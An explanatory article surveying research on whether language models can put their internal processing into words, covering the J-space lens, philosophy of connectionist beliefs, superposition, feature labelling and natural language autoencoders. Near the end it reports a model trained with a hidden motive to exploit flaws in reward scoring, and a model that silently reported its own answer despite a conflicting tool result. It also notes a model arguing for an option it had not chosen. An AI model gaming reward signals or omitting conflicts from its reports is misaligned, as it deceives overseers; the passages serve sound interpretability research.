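Gurnee and colleagues also tested the model on fourteen tasks while suppressing the J-space. At each point in the text, they removed the ten strongest word directions across a range of layers, except for words that the model was about to say. Even the heaviest suppression hardly affected the model's ability to tell whether a text was positive or negative, or whether a sentence was grammatical. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions like the one about the spider. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

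One might object that easy tasks survive almost any damage. A test with Spanish passages deals with this, because every task in it depended on the same fact. The researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
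| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | yes | yes |

For the last task, the passage contained a French sentence, and the model still detected it. Across eight passages, the exchange changed the reported language and the answers that depended on it in nearly every trial, but had almost no effect on the other two tasks. "Spanish" ranked high in the lens during all four tasks, so the model can represent a word in this form without using it for the task.

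The researchers made this exchange only in the question, so the model could have continued in Spanish by relying on the untouched passage. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Models track the length of a line so that they can break the next one in the right place. When the model was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and exchanging any count in the forties for one in the sixties throughout the text didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46" without the exchange and "65" with it.

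A model can therefore classify using processing outside the part it reports from. Sorting the positive and negative texts is the clearest example, because it is a judgement in the ordinary sense. If someone asks the model why it called a review negative, its explanation will draw largely on the J-space, which the classification hardly needed. The explanation might still be true, but the accuracy of the classification is not evidence that it is.

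The model can report some of the information it used. It could give the length of the line when asked, although it hadn't needed the J-space to break the line. But the answer "46" doesn't describe how the count led to a line break. The question also brought the number into the J-space, so asking changed the processing, much as Ericsson and Simon warned that asking people for explanations can change theirs.

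### What a model could say but doesn't

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues produced something close to choice blindness. They asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Then they wrote the start of its reply, giving the option it had not preferred. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they started its reply with a factual mistake or with a choice that clearly didn't fit the person described, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

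Unlike the people with the photographs, the model showed a sign of registering the swap. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens just after the option the researchers had written. The test doesn't show what this state does, and "but" is a vague word. Still, the result suggests that a misleading explanation can occur even when the model holds information against it in a form it could put into words.

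The researchers also asked models to describe their own stream of consciousness. With part of the J-space suppressed, the models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions became mechanical and mentioned feelings much less. The same thing happened when they described someone else opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The vivid language about themselves therefore seems to depend on a general ability to describe experience, so it is poor evidence of any special access to their own states. (Whether the models have experiences at all is a different question.)

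### How the human brain compares

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the *global neuronal workspace* theory, which inspired this research. According to the theory, specialized parts of the brain do most of their work without our awareness. A small selection of information becomes available to all of them at once, and people can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it for new purposes. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space has much the same function, because it is small, reportable, widely used within the network, and necessary for flexible reasoning but not for routine tasks. They were particularly impressed that it emerged from training without anyone designing it.

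They also stress several differences. Information enters the human workspace abruptly, about a quarter of a second after a person sees something, and either gets in or doesn't. Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of such a threshold in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model inputs that blended the names of two countries. In the early layers the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network it usually settled near one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache find this suggestive but think abrupt entry in the model still needs a full demonstration.

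The J-space also seems to hold more than people can keep in mind, with about 25 active word directions compared with three or four items. But many of these words are aspects of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at a time, which is much closer to the human limit.

The theory predicts that the human workspace depends on particular nerve cells with long connections across the brain, whereas the J-space shares all its units with the rest of the network. Human thoughts can also continue in loops of brain activity without new input. A transformer processes each piece of text in a single pass from first layer to last, and can extend its thinking only by writing something and reading it back. Dehaene and Naccache add that the model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so any sense of self it has is probably very unlike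 a person's.

The most important difference for self-report may be memory. People forget their intermediate results within seconds, which is why Ericsson and Simon wanted reports during the task. A transformer's attention can retrieve information from its processing at any earlier point in the conversation. A model could therefore in principle explain its past judgements better than a person can, but Haiku's account of carrying the one shows that access to this record isn't enough. Researchers would probably have to reward the model in training for using the record accurately, as Plunkett, Morris and colleagues did with the preferences about flats.

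### Outside checks and the limits of single words

Anthropic was studying its own models, and outsiders can't examine Claude's weights. But it released code for the lens and published three invited responses, including Dehaene and Naccache's, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, tried some of the experiments with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. Swapping word directions had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The experiments on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed, though he thinks his team may have made a mistake or the model may have been too weak. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so these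 results didn't show that Qwen was using a separate intermediate step. Even so, Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory that the lens partly reveals.

In another response, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that some of a model's representations are unusually easy for it to report and reuse, but they are less sure that these belong to one system. The lens finds directions that affect what the model says, which might have little else in common. One might help with arithmetic and another with stories, each through its own mechanism. The doubt is reasonable because Gurnee and colleagues haven't yet explained how information gets into the J-space.

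The lens also limits the results, since it has one direction for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. If a model recognizes a "prompt injection", text that someone has planted to hijack its instructions, the lens lists "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to connect them. It may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, and some of its lists can't be interpreted at all. An idea that takes a whole sentence to express might not appear. The model may therefore be able to report some of what is outside the J-space in longer phrases. Other researchers have built tools that translate activations into full sentences.

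## Why a process may not fit the words people have

Even a system with full access to its own processing might be unable to describe it, because the words people have may not fit. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several reasons to expect this. People often confuse these reasons, but the reasons support different conclusions, and there are much better replies to some than to others.

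### No unit for the word to name

Paul Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) argues that everyday concepts describe a neural network only approximately. (Connectionism uses such networks to study thinking.) An exact account has to refer to units and weights, and most units in a trained network don't stand for anything that has a name. Smolensky compared the two kinds of account to classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts very well where a thrown ball will land, but quantum mechanics is more accurate and also covers atoms. Similarly, "she thinks the site is unreliable" may predict what she will do without describing exactly how she comes to do it.

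Elsewhere Smolensky gave the example of a network that represents a cup of coffee with units for details such as hot liquid, a burnt smell, curved porcelain, and brown liquid touching porcelain. Removing the details that an empty cup shares leaves the hot liquid, the burnt smell, and the brown liquid touching porcelain. These represent coffee, but only coffee in a cup. Coffee in a tin would leave a different set of details. The sets are similar enough to make "coffee" a useful word, though it doesn't exactly name any single pattern. A useful approximation is still a description, so Smolensky's view doesn't imply that a network's process can't be put into words.

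In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew the more drastic conclusion that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, people don't have beliefs at all, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether memory does work like that. A reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs could use the same argument to conclude that memory doesn't work that way.

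The argument starts from how people talk about beliefs. They treat each belief as a separate state that can have an effect on one occasion and none on another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He could have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, and people assume there is a fact about which he used.

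Ramsey and colleagues wanted to show a system for which there is no such fact. They trained a small network, Network A, to say whether sixteen statements about dogs, cats and fish were true. Each statement was a row of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Four of the sixteen were:

| Statement | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
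| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | false |

The sixteen input units fed a middle layer of four units, which fed a single output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two statements that were not in its training data, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", so it was doing more than looking up stored answers.

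Everything Network A has learned is in 68 weights and five *biases*, fixed amounts that units add to the signals they receive. An input of 0 contributes nothing, so only 41 of these 73 numbers affect the answer to "Dogs have fur". Of those 41, 33 also affect the answer to "Cats have fur", and 33 affect the answer to "Fish have fleas". No weight affects only the answer about dogs' fur.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen statements and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed throughout, and nobody could tell which difference represented the added fact. The researchers concluded that the many possible networks that represent dogs as having fur have nothing useful in common when described by their units and weights.

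Differences between the weights of A and B don't show how B stored the extra statement, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn exactly the same statements. Networks with different weights can also have a good deal in common. Laakso and Cottrell found this in their colour networks when they compared the distances between each network's internal states.

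Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, found a gap in the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. They conclude that the representation of a particular statement can't cause anything because no separate part of the network represents that statement. This follows only if a cause has to be a separate part, which they don't argue for. A crowd, for example, can block a street that nobody in it could block alone.

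Egan adds that beliefs could be real causes even if they played no part in a science of networks. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with a distinct effect, although its chemical structure may have no special place in biochemistry. This is not a very good example, because in the 1950s biochemists traced the disease to a change in a single amino acid. Gresham's law is a better one, because it holds even though money is not a concept in physics.

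According to Egan, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel described a very simple network in which each representation is spread over many parts but can still be added or deleted on its own. A made-up example with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how this is possible. Suppose storing fact P adds 1 to both weights, while storing fact Q adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. A system that stores both facts has weights of 2 and 0, and each weight depends on both facts. Subtracting 1 from each weight deletes P and leaves 1 and −1, the weights of a system that had stored only Q.

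Even where nobody can separate the facts like this, an account of a system's weights needn't rule out an account of its beliefs, just as a description of how a car's engine works doesn't rule out that someone drove the car to work.

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding a hidden but separate code for each fact would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers have since found something like this in the activations of language models. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the state for "Spanish" with the one for "French" inside Claude, the model named a French author but kept writing fluent Spanish. The state for "Spanish" apparently affected one task but not the other, much as Clouseau's belief about the train might.

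Ramsey and colleagues answered a similar suggestion about Network A by pointing out that an activation lasts only while the network handles an input, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and hardly ever think about it. This is a fair point about beliefs, but the steps of a judgement are temporary too, so it gives little reason to think that nobody could name them.

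### A word that only partly fits

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a review was favourable, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think such names mislead because they encourage people to assume that the unit tracks sentiment as they understand it. They suggest adding a small *M*, for "machine", to the word as a reminder that the two concepts overlap but are not the same.

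Suppose that people call 500 of 1,000 reviews favourable and that the unit is also active for 500, with 450 reviews in both groups. The unit's activity matches people's judgement on 900 reviews, so "sentiment" seems a reasonable name. The 100 mismatches may still follow a rule. If the unit is active for sarcastic praise and inactive for grudging praise, "favourable wording, taken literally" would fit all 1,000 reviews. If the mismatches follow no rule, an accurate description has to list them one by one. Dennett's test for a real pattern applies here again, and it suggests that partial overlap is a serious obstacle only when the mismatches are irregular.

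Hewitt and colleagues assume, without testing it, that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would differ on close inspection. People also disagree with one another about concepts such as sarcasm, so the premise has to be that machines differ from people in ways that people don't differ from one another. Hewitt and colleagues point to inputs that fool a machine but not a person, such as a meaningless word that drastically changes a model's reply. They also expect the gap to widen as machines become better than people at more things, because people won't already have concepts for things they can't do themselves.

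Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept by combining existing words, but they think that doing this instead of coining new words would stifle communication. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

A long and clumsy description of a process is still a description, so the lack of a word for it is a practical problem, though it can be a severe one. If an explanation uses ten unfamiliar concepts, and the definition of each uses ten more, the reader has to follow a hundred and ten definitions before the explanation makes sense. The full explanation could be correct and still be too much for anyone to keep in mind.

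People can also learn concepts that they had no word for. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in it that human players didn't have, and taught some to four of the world's best grandmasters. But they were looking for concepts that people could learn, so their success doesn't show what share of a machine's concepts are learnable. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people learn best when a new concept is only just beyond what they already understand, so a beginner would probably have learned much less than the grandmasters.

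*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates ideas that people were unlikely to think of, but can understand once somebody presents them, from concepts that people may be unable to represent at all. The grandmasters learned ideas of the first kind. Only a concept that nobody could ever represent would make part of a process permanently impossible to describe in human words. Such a concept would be hard to confirm, because repeated failures to explain it might only mean that nobody has found a good explanation yet.

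### More detail than words can carry

Words leave out detail by design. Hewitt and colleagues point out that nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table, because such a word would hardly ever be useful. The amount left out can be roughly measured in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so a hundred words convey at most about 1,560 bits. A single activation of 4,096 numbers, with 8 bits for each, can hold 32,768 bits. It seems to follow that a hundred words must leave out at least 95% of the activation.

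These figures are upper limits, and neither the words nor the activation is likely to come close to them. A text reaches 15.6 bits a word only if every word is equally likely to come next, which would make it gibberish. At the rate Shieber assumed for speech, a hundred words carry only about 500 bits. The activation reaches its limit only if each number takes all 256 possible values equally often and independently of the others, and real activations are far more regular.

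The input also limits how much information an activation can hold. Apart from small rounding differences, the weights and the input determine every activation in a network. A twenty-word question carries at most about 312 bits, so the activation can't carry more than that about which question it was. Anyone with a copy of the network could recover all 4,096 numbers in the activation by running it on those twenty words. The phrase "the activation at layer 12 for this question" is therefore enough to specify the numbers, but it doesn't explain them.

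The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how hard a process is to explain. An explanation has to pick out the few facts that made a difference, and the verdict "reliable" or "unreliable" carries only one bit. When someone adds the digits of 4,827, their brain is also keeping them upright and sensing the temperature of the room, but an account of the sum can safely leave this out. One would need to show that words leave out something that affected the judgement, and the ceilings can't show that.

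In *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states* (2024), Xu Ji and colleagues similarly use information to explain why experiences are hard to describe. They propose that an experience is *ineffable*, or impossible to put fully into words, to the extent that information about it is lost on the way from the original brain state through memory to speech. They suggest that working memory tends to settle into certain stable patterns, so that slightly different experiences leave the same memory, and that words then group different memories together.

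The loss is the uncertainty that remains about the original state after one has heard the words. Suppose there are 16 equally likely shades and four colour words, each covering four shades. It takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits to identify a shade, but a colour word supplies only 2. A listener who hears "red" still has four shades to choose from, so the loss is

H(shade | word) = 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

This makes ineffability a matter of degree, and much less mysterious than it sounds. Almost everything is then a little ineffable, including the shape of a potato. The measure also treats all bits alike, though some matter much more than others, such as the one that distinguishes grass with a tiger in it from grass without.

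Ji and colleagues also argue that people understand each other's descriptions better when their minds work in similar ways, because the listener can fill in some of what the words leave out. Someone who hears that a room was "stuffy" remembers what stuffy rooms are like. If a machine's states are unlike ours, we can fill in less of what its descriptions leave out, even if its word choice is as good as anyone's could be.

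Adding more words doesn't always help, because people can't use a name if they can't recognize what it refers to. The philosopher Diana Raffman explains in *On the Persistence of Phenomenology* (1995) that people can distinguish many more pitches and colours by direct comparison than they can identify one at a time. She cites estimates that listeners can tell apart about 1,400 steps of pitch but recognize only about 80 categories, and that people can reliably identify only a dozen or so hues without a comparison. Someone who sees two slightly different reds side by side could name them "red-31" and "red-32", but if they saw one of them alone the next day, they wouldn't know which name to use.

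People can get round this limit by using samples and instruments to specify a shade. A customer can hold a paint card against a wall, and a machine can mix paint from a code. A researcher can also store an activation exactly and measure how far another one is from it. Raffman's point is only about what people can recognize unaided, which limits the words that could become part of ordinary speech.

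### Several features in the same units

Researchers often find single units that respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units. It does this by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations, so features share the same units.

In this invented example, a layer of two units represents three topics. The topics are like three arrows of equal length, pointing outwards from the centre of a circle and 120 degrees apart.

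| Topic present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the network checks for a topic by multiplying each unit's activity by the topic's number for that unit and adding the results. If the text is about football, the check for football gives (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. The checks for dogs and tax both give about −0.5. If the network treats negative results as zero, it detects only football.

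If the text is about dogs and football, the activities add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The checks for dogs and football give 0.5 each and the check for tax gives −1, so the network still detects the right two topics, but more weakly. If all three topics are present, the activities cancel to zero and the network can't distinguish this text from one that mentions none of them. Sharing units therefore works best when the features seldom occur together. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn to represent more features than they have units when each feature is rare.

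The second unit is hard to name because its activity goes up for football, goes down for tax and doesn't change for dogs, and no language has a word for that. But the three topics have ordinary names. The difficulty comes from trying to name units when the features are directions, and programs that search large models for directions have found many that people can name. Superposition therefore shows that the parts of a network may lack names, which is a much weaker claim than that its process lacks a name.

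With superposition, a network can keep its features separate even when they share parts. Network A could therefore have separate features even though each weight helped to encode many statements at once, which impressed Ramsey and colleagues. Researchers would still have to work out what each direction represents, and more than one set of directions may fit, just as several explanations can fit one network.

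### Factors that experts can't name

Psychologists have long looked for nameable dimensions in test results. If people who get question 3 right also tend to get questions 8 and 15 right, *factor analysis* explains this with a hidden quantity, or factor, that affects all three answers. An expert then reads the questions and tries to name the factor. If all three require algebra, the expert might call it "algebra".

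In August 2026, researchers reported that experts could interpret the factors behind people's test performance but not those behind language models' performance. This could be because models find questions easy or hard for reasons that people have no words for, or because the experts knew more about people. Teachers spend years learning how students go wrong, and few have spent as long studying chatbots' mistakes.

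*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares people with six chatbots one question at a time, on a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. The method looks for questions that are unusually hard for one group compared with its performance on the rest of the test. For example, if students get question 12 right 80% of the time and chatbots with the same total score get it right 30% of the time, something about that question must be harder for chatbots. Subject experts then examine such questions. Identifying the questions doesn't explain why they are unusual, but it gives the experts something more concrete to describe than a factor.

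Other researchers have found factors they could name in language models' results. *IQ Test for LLMs* (2025) analyses the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and identifies skills such as quantitative reasoning, understanding sentences and ethical judgement. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and finds three factors, which it calls quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and misconception resistance.

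These names deserve some suspicion too. The analysis of 5,055 models uses three factors partly because that made the results easy to interpret, so it is unsurprising that the factors could be named. The questions also came from existing collections designed to test particular skills. For example, the factor named "quantitative reasoning" is the one that most affects results on a collection of arithmetic word problems.

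Whether a factor has an obvious name can also depend on how researchers set up the axes. Suppose one factor is reading skill and another is arithmetic skill. "Reading plus arithmetic" and "reading minus arithmetic" would account for the same scores equally well, but the second would be much harder to name. Researchers therefore usually rotate the axes until each question depends mainly on a few factors, as *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* does. If a factor has no obvious name, the models may be strange, or the axes may just be in an awkward position.

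A factor describes how test takers differ from one another, not the steps in anyone's process. If every model used the same bizarre method equally well, the method would produce no differences between them, so no factor would reveal it. A factor with a familiar name can also cover different processes. People who add digits and people who carry remainders could all score highly on "quantitative reasoning".

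### Why brains are hard to describe too

Most of these difficulties also arise with people, who were Raffman's subject. Egan remarks that beliefs presumably don't correspond to separate groups of nerve cells any more than they correspond to separate units in a network. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that many cells towards the front of monkeys' brains respond to mixtures of aspects of a task, so naming those cells would be as awkward as naming the unit for football and tax. The amount of information is a difficulty with brains too, since a million nerve cells, each either firing or silent, could hold a million bits, about thirty times the maximum for an activation of 4,096 numbers.

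The argument about missing concepts is a partial exception. People developed their words while talking about their own feelings and opinions, so "sentiment" probably fits a human reader better than it fits a unit in a network. But the word names the reader's verdict that the review is favourable, not the steps that led to it. People have no everyday words for how a reader gets from letters to the impression that a critic was bored.

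A process being hard to put into words is no evidence that it differs from a human one. People can miss this because they tend to compare a network's activations with a person's explanation, which is the mismatch in level of detail that Bechtel and Mundale objected to. A librarian can say that she distrusted a website because it named no authors, and that sounds far more intelligible than 4,096 activation values. But a chatbot can say the same thing, and a recording of the librarian's nerve cells would be at least as hard to read as the activation values.

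## How much can be put into words, with old terms or new ones

Researchers can explain an activation without listing its thousands of numbers. They can label the features in it, have another model describe it in a paragraph, invent a word for it, or show people examples until they understand it. Optimists think such methods could, in principle, explain almost everything important that happens inside a network.

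### The case for optimism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this view *explanatory optimism*. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.) The strong version is that people can understand everything important about how an intelligent system behaves, as long as its knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". Both versions assume that people have all the time, notes and software they need, and allow that they may have to learn new concepts.

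The view would be wrong if networks relied heavily on concepts that no explanation could make clear to a person, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present explanatory optimism as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. They also leave the class of complexity undefined, so nobody can test the strong version yet. But other parts of their paper give some reason to believe the conjecture. A network that handles new cases well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and a shorter description can capture a regularity. AlphaZero is also an encouraging precedent. It learned chess without seeing a human game, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between its internal representations and human chess concepts.

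People can't always understand a short description, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that compressing a computer file doesn't make it clearer. They also compare their conjecture to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, which suggests that one sufficiently capable mind might be able to understand any other. This comparison seems weak, because simulating something is different from understanding it. A clerk could do a network's multiplications on paper and get all its answers without learning why it classifies a website as unreliable.

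Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the intermediate steps of a good explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, so getting the right output isn't enough. This standard is close to strong equivalence. Most existing methods are meant for the easier task of describing what one internal state contains.

### Labels for single features

To label a feature, a program collects the passages that activate it most strongly. A language model then reads them and proposes a label for what they have in common, such as "dogs". To score the label, researchers give a model the label and some new text, and ask it to predict how active the feature will be at each word. They compare the predictions with the real activity.

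Suppose the text is "The puppy chased the ball" and the feature's activity at the five words is 0, 8, 1, 0 and 2. A model given only the label "dogs" might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is about 0.97, so the label looks excellent.

A label that fits the examples that activate a feature most strongly might look much worse on a wider range of text. Suppose a feature labelled "dogs" is active at 200 words in a large sample. The sample contains 100 words about dogs, and 80 of them activate the feature. The label is then right for 80 of the 100 words it picks out, but it misses 120 of the 200 that activate the feature. If the 80 words about dogs also activate it most strongly, a test that uses only the strongest examples will not reveal the other 120.

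Early labels did badly on stricter tests. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 units of one kind in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and only a little over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8. Jing Huang and colleagues then checked whether high-scoring labels picked out the right text and whether changing the units affected the model's behaviour as the labels implied. They found high error rates and little or no such effect.

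Researchers now mostly label directions rather than units, and they find the directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks each activation down into a few features from a very large set. The scoring has changed too. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed a test that needs less computation, in which a model is given a mixture of passages and uses the label to pick out the ones that should activate the feature. Some of the passages don't activate it, so the test also catches labels that are too broad.

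The way models write the labels has changed less. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe the practice at Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labelled features from openly available models. An outside model still looks for the pattern in a set of passages, and its answer depends on how researchers word the request and which passages they include. Lin and Chanin say people make many of these choices by feel. Producing labels with the best models is also expensive, and scoring them costs even more.

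Even a perfect label names only one ingredient of an activation, and a list of labels, like the word lists from the Jacobian lens, doesn't show how the ingredients are related.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A paragraph can express such relations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models to describe whole activations. Both models start as copies of the one under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

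The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two activations. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and rebuilding every activation perfectly scores 1. If the average guess misses by a squared distance of 10 and the rebuilt activation by 3, the score is 0.7.

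Before the main training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each. Training the pair on these lists brought its score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Two models that train together could develop a private code that looks like English. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, reordered their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The initial practice seems to have been important, because some early runs without it produced garbled text while the score kept rising.

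These scores are far higher than the figure from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the part of Claude's activations it was poised to put into words accounted for at most 10% of the variance. One reason is that their method was limited to single words. An outside translator can write hundreds of words, state how things are related, and describe information that wouldn't lead the model itself to output anything in particular. The reconstructor has also learned what activations are usually like, so if the text mentions a French recipe, it can fill in much of what normally goes with one. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them isn't the amount of information that a model has but can't put into words.

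A text that scores 0.7 may contain more or less than 70% of what matters, because the score measures only how much of the variance the text explains. In an earlier example, an easy property moved a network's state ten times as far as a hard one. If both vary equally often and independently, the hard property accounts for only 1/101 of the variance. A text could leave out the hard property and still score 0.99, even if that property was important, such as whether there was a tiger in the grass. This makes variance explained a poor way to define "most" in the weak version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, though they mention it as an option.

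Lin and Chanin also used the verbalizer to label single features, and the labels were sometimes reasonable. To score existing labels, they turned each one into an activation with the reconstructor and compared the result with the feature, but the match was almost always very bad. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's own description worked better, but it is a weaker check because two descriptions can agree and both be wrong. They present this as informal experimentation and say they don't know why it sometimes works.

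### Invented details and a planned rhyme

The texts often contain false statements. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer's output attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a passage that didn't contain them. For a passage about Korean historical records, the output named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The outputs were right about general themes more often than about names and quotations. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring words.

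More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, even though removing a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Anyone can check a claim about a passage by reading the passage, but as Anthropic acknowledges, claims about what the model was working out are much harder to check.

One way to check a verbalizer's description of an activation is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two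 to the model's real activation.

The edit worked about half the time, giving endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other results were odd, like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers completely replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

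Adding "mouse" to an activation might only make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't supply a number. This suggests the edit changed something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

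### What a state contains and how the judgement came about

Suppose a verbalizer describes a network's final state for 4,827 as "this number is divisible by 3". The description could be accurate and still fit equally well with adding the digits, carrying a remainder or looking up the answer in a table. Descriptions of the state after each digit would be more useful. If they gave totals such as 14 and 21, that would be strong evidence against carrying a remainder. They still wouldn't show how the network added the 7 to the 14, or whether it used the totals at all.

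Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their method can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model follows. Each autoencoder reads a single layer, so it misses whatever happens between layers.

In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculating tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and gone back to it. The researchers tested this explanation with a different method, which estimates how features affect one another, and found that the model had drawn on both numbers but relied more on its own. The texts provided a good hypothesis about the process, but most of the evidence for it came from the second method.

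A description of one state can sometimes reveal a reason behind many judgements. In another experiment, automated investigators examined a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its trainers had taught it to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. A sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive that connected them. The verbalizer's texts sometimes mentioned the motive. According to Anthropic, investigators with the verbalizer but without the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those without the verbalizer.

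The verbalizer may have succeeded by decoding the motive from the activation, or by detecting only the chocolate and adding the motive from what it had already learned. It began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the same supposed flaws.

### Inventing words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words mislead people about machines, and they have tried adding new words to a model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a word and adjust only its numbers until requests that use the word get the intended kind of answer. The rest of the model stays the same, so the new word has no effect unless someone uses it.

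Two of the new words stood for qualities people wanted in a model's answers. One made the model, an older version of Google's Gemma, far more likely to write answers of a requested length. The unmodified model had never done this in the test. The other word made its answers more varied. When the researchers asked the unmodified model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. With the new word, its guesses were spread much more widely.

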